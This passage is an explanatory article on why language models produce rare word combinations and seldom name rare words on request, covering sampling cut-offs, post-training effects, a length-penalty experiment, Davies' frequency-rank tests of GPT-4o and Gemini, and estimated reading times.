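Common words can form a rare sequence. Clark and colleagues' example is "reader-patience budget", three ordinary words that people rarely put together. Another example comes from Claude Opus 5, which wrote that every test "was verified red against the original", using the programmers' term for a failing test. Ten thousand common words can form 100 million ordered pairs, most of which make no sense or never come up.

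Sampling cut-offs don't prevent such phrases, because they act on the model's probabilities and not on how often people use a phrase. Suppose *budget* follows *patience* once in 100,000 times in human writing, but a model gives it a probability of 0.3. Top-p would keep it and make it slightly more probable. The same rule could remove *dirge* a few lines later. The two findings also come from different models, since Awad and colleagues tested only fairly small ones.

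Post-training seems to create these preferences. In the Olmo family of open models, the version tuned to follow instructions used rare sequences more than the base model did, and the version trained to reason used them even more. Clark and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code rewards correct answers whether or not people can follow them, and that pressure to save tokens then favors compressed wording.

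To test part of this idea, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn descriptions of events into sentences, with a penalty for each token. Without a second penalty that kept the model close to its original behavior, even the smallest length penalty made it almost always drop the optional "that" from phrases such as "the book that the professor wrote". It also dropped "that" in constructions that weren't part of this training. So a length penalty can change a model's wording, but the experiment tested optional words rather than rare sequences.

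The problem may already be easing. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of features linked to difficult reading, but the difference was clear in only eight.

### Can a model name a rare word when asked?

If cut-offs were the only obstacle, models should produce rare words when asked for them directly. In *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, Davies (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro for five English adjectives near each of the frequency ranks 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000, then looked up the words' actual ranks in a billion-word collection of American English at English-Corpora.org.

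All 25 of GPT-4o's words were more common than requested, as were 22 of Gemini's. GPT-4o missed the requested rank by an average of about 18,800 places, and Gemini by about 16,100. GPT-4o's five suggestions for rank 50,000 included *volatile* (7,828th) and *elusive* (8,104th), and the rarest was *jovial* (23,530th).

The models did much better when they were given the words. In another test in *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, they sorted 25 adjectives into the same five levels. GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.72 levels and Gemini by 1.04. GPT-4o placed *obdurate* near rank 30,000 (it is actually near 40,000), so it could recognize the word as rare to some extent, but it offered *pristine* when asked for a word at that level.

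This test was small and used models that are now old, and few people could name the 50,000th most common word in English either. Davies (2026) repeated the conclusion in *Why not just use AI instead of corpora?* but still relied on the 2025 tests.

### When is a missing word an error?

Writing "song" where a novelist would have written "dirge" is less precise but not false. A cut-off could cause a factual error only by removing the correct word, which seldom happens when the model has learned the answer. After "The medical term for the breakdown of muscle tissue is", a model that has learned *rhabdomyolysis* should give its first token a high probability, and every cut-off rule keeps the most probable token. If the correct word ranks low enough to be removed, the model would rarely have written it even without the cut-off.

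Hard-to-read phrasing is a problem even when every statement is true, but neither October study measured how well people understood the text. Cekini and colleagues estimated reading times with a program trained on eye-tracking data. It predicted that readers would spend 1.6% longer on each word of GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites but 1.2% less time on a whole article, because the rewrites were shorter.
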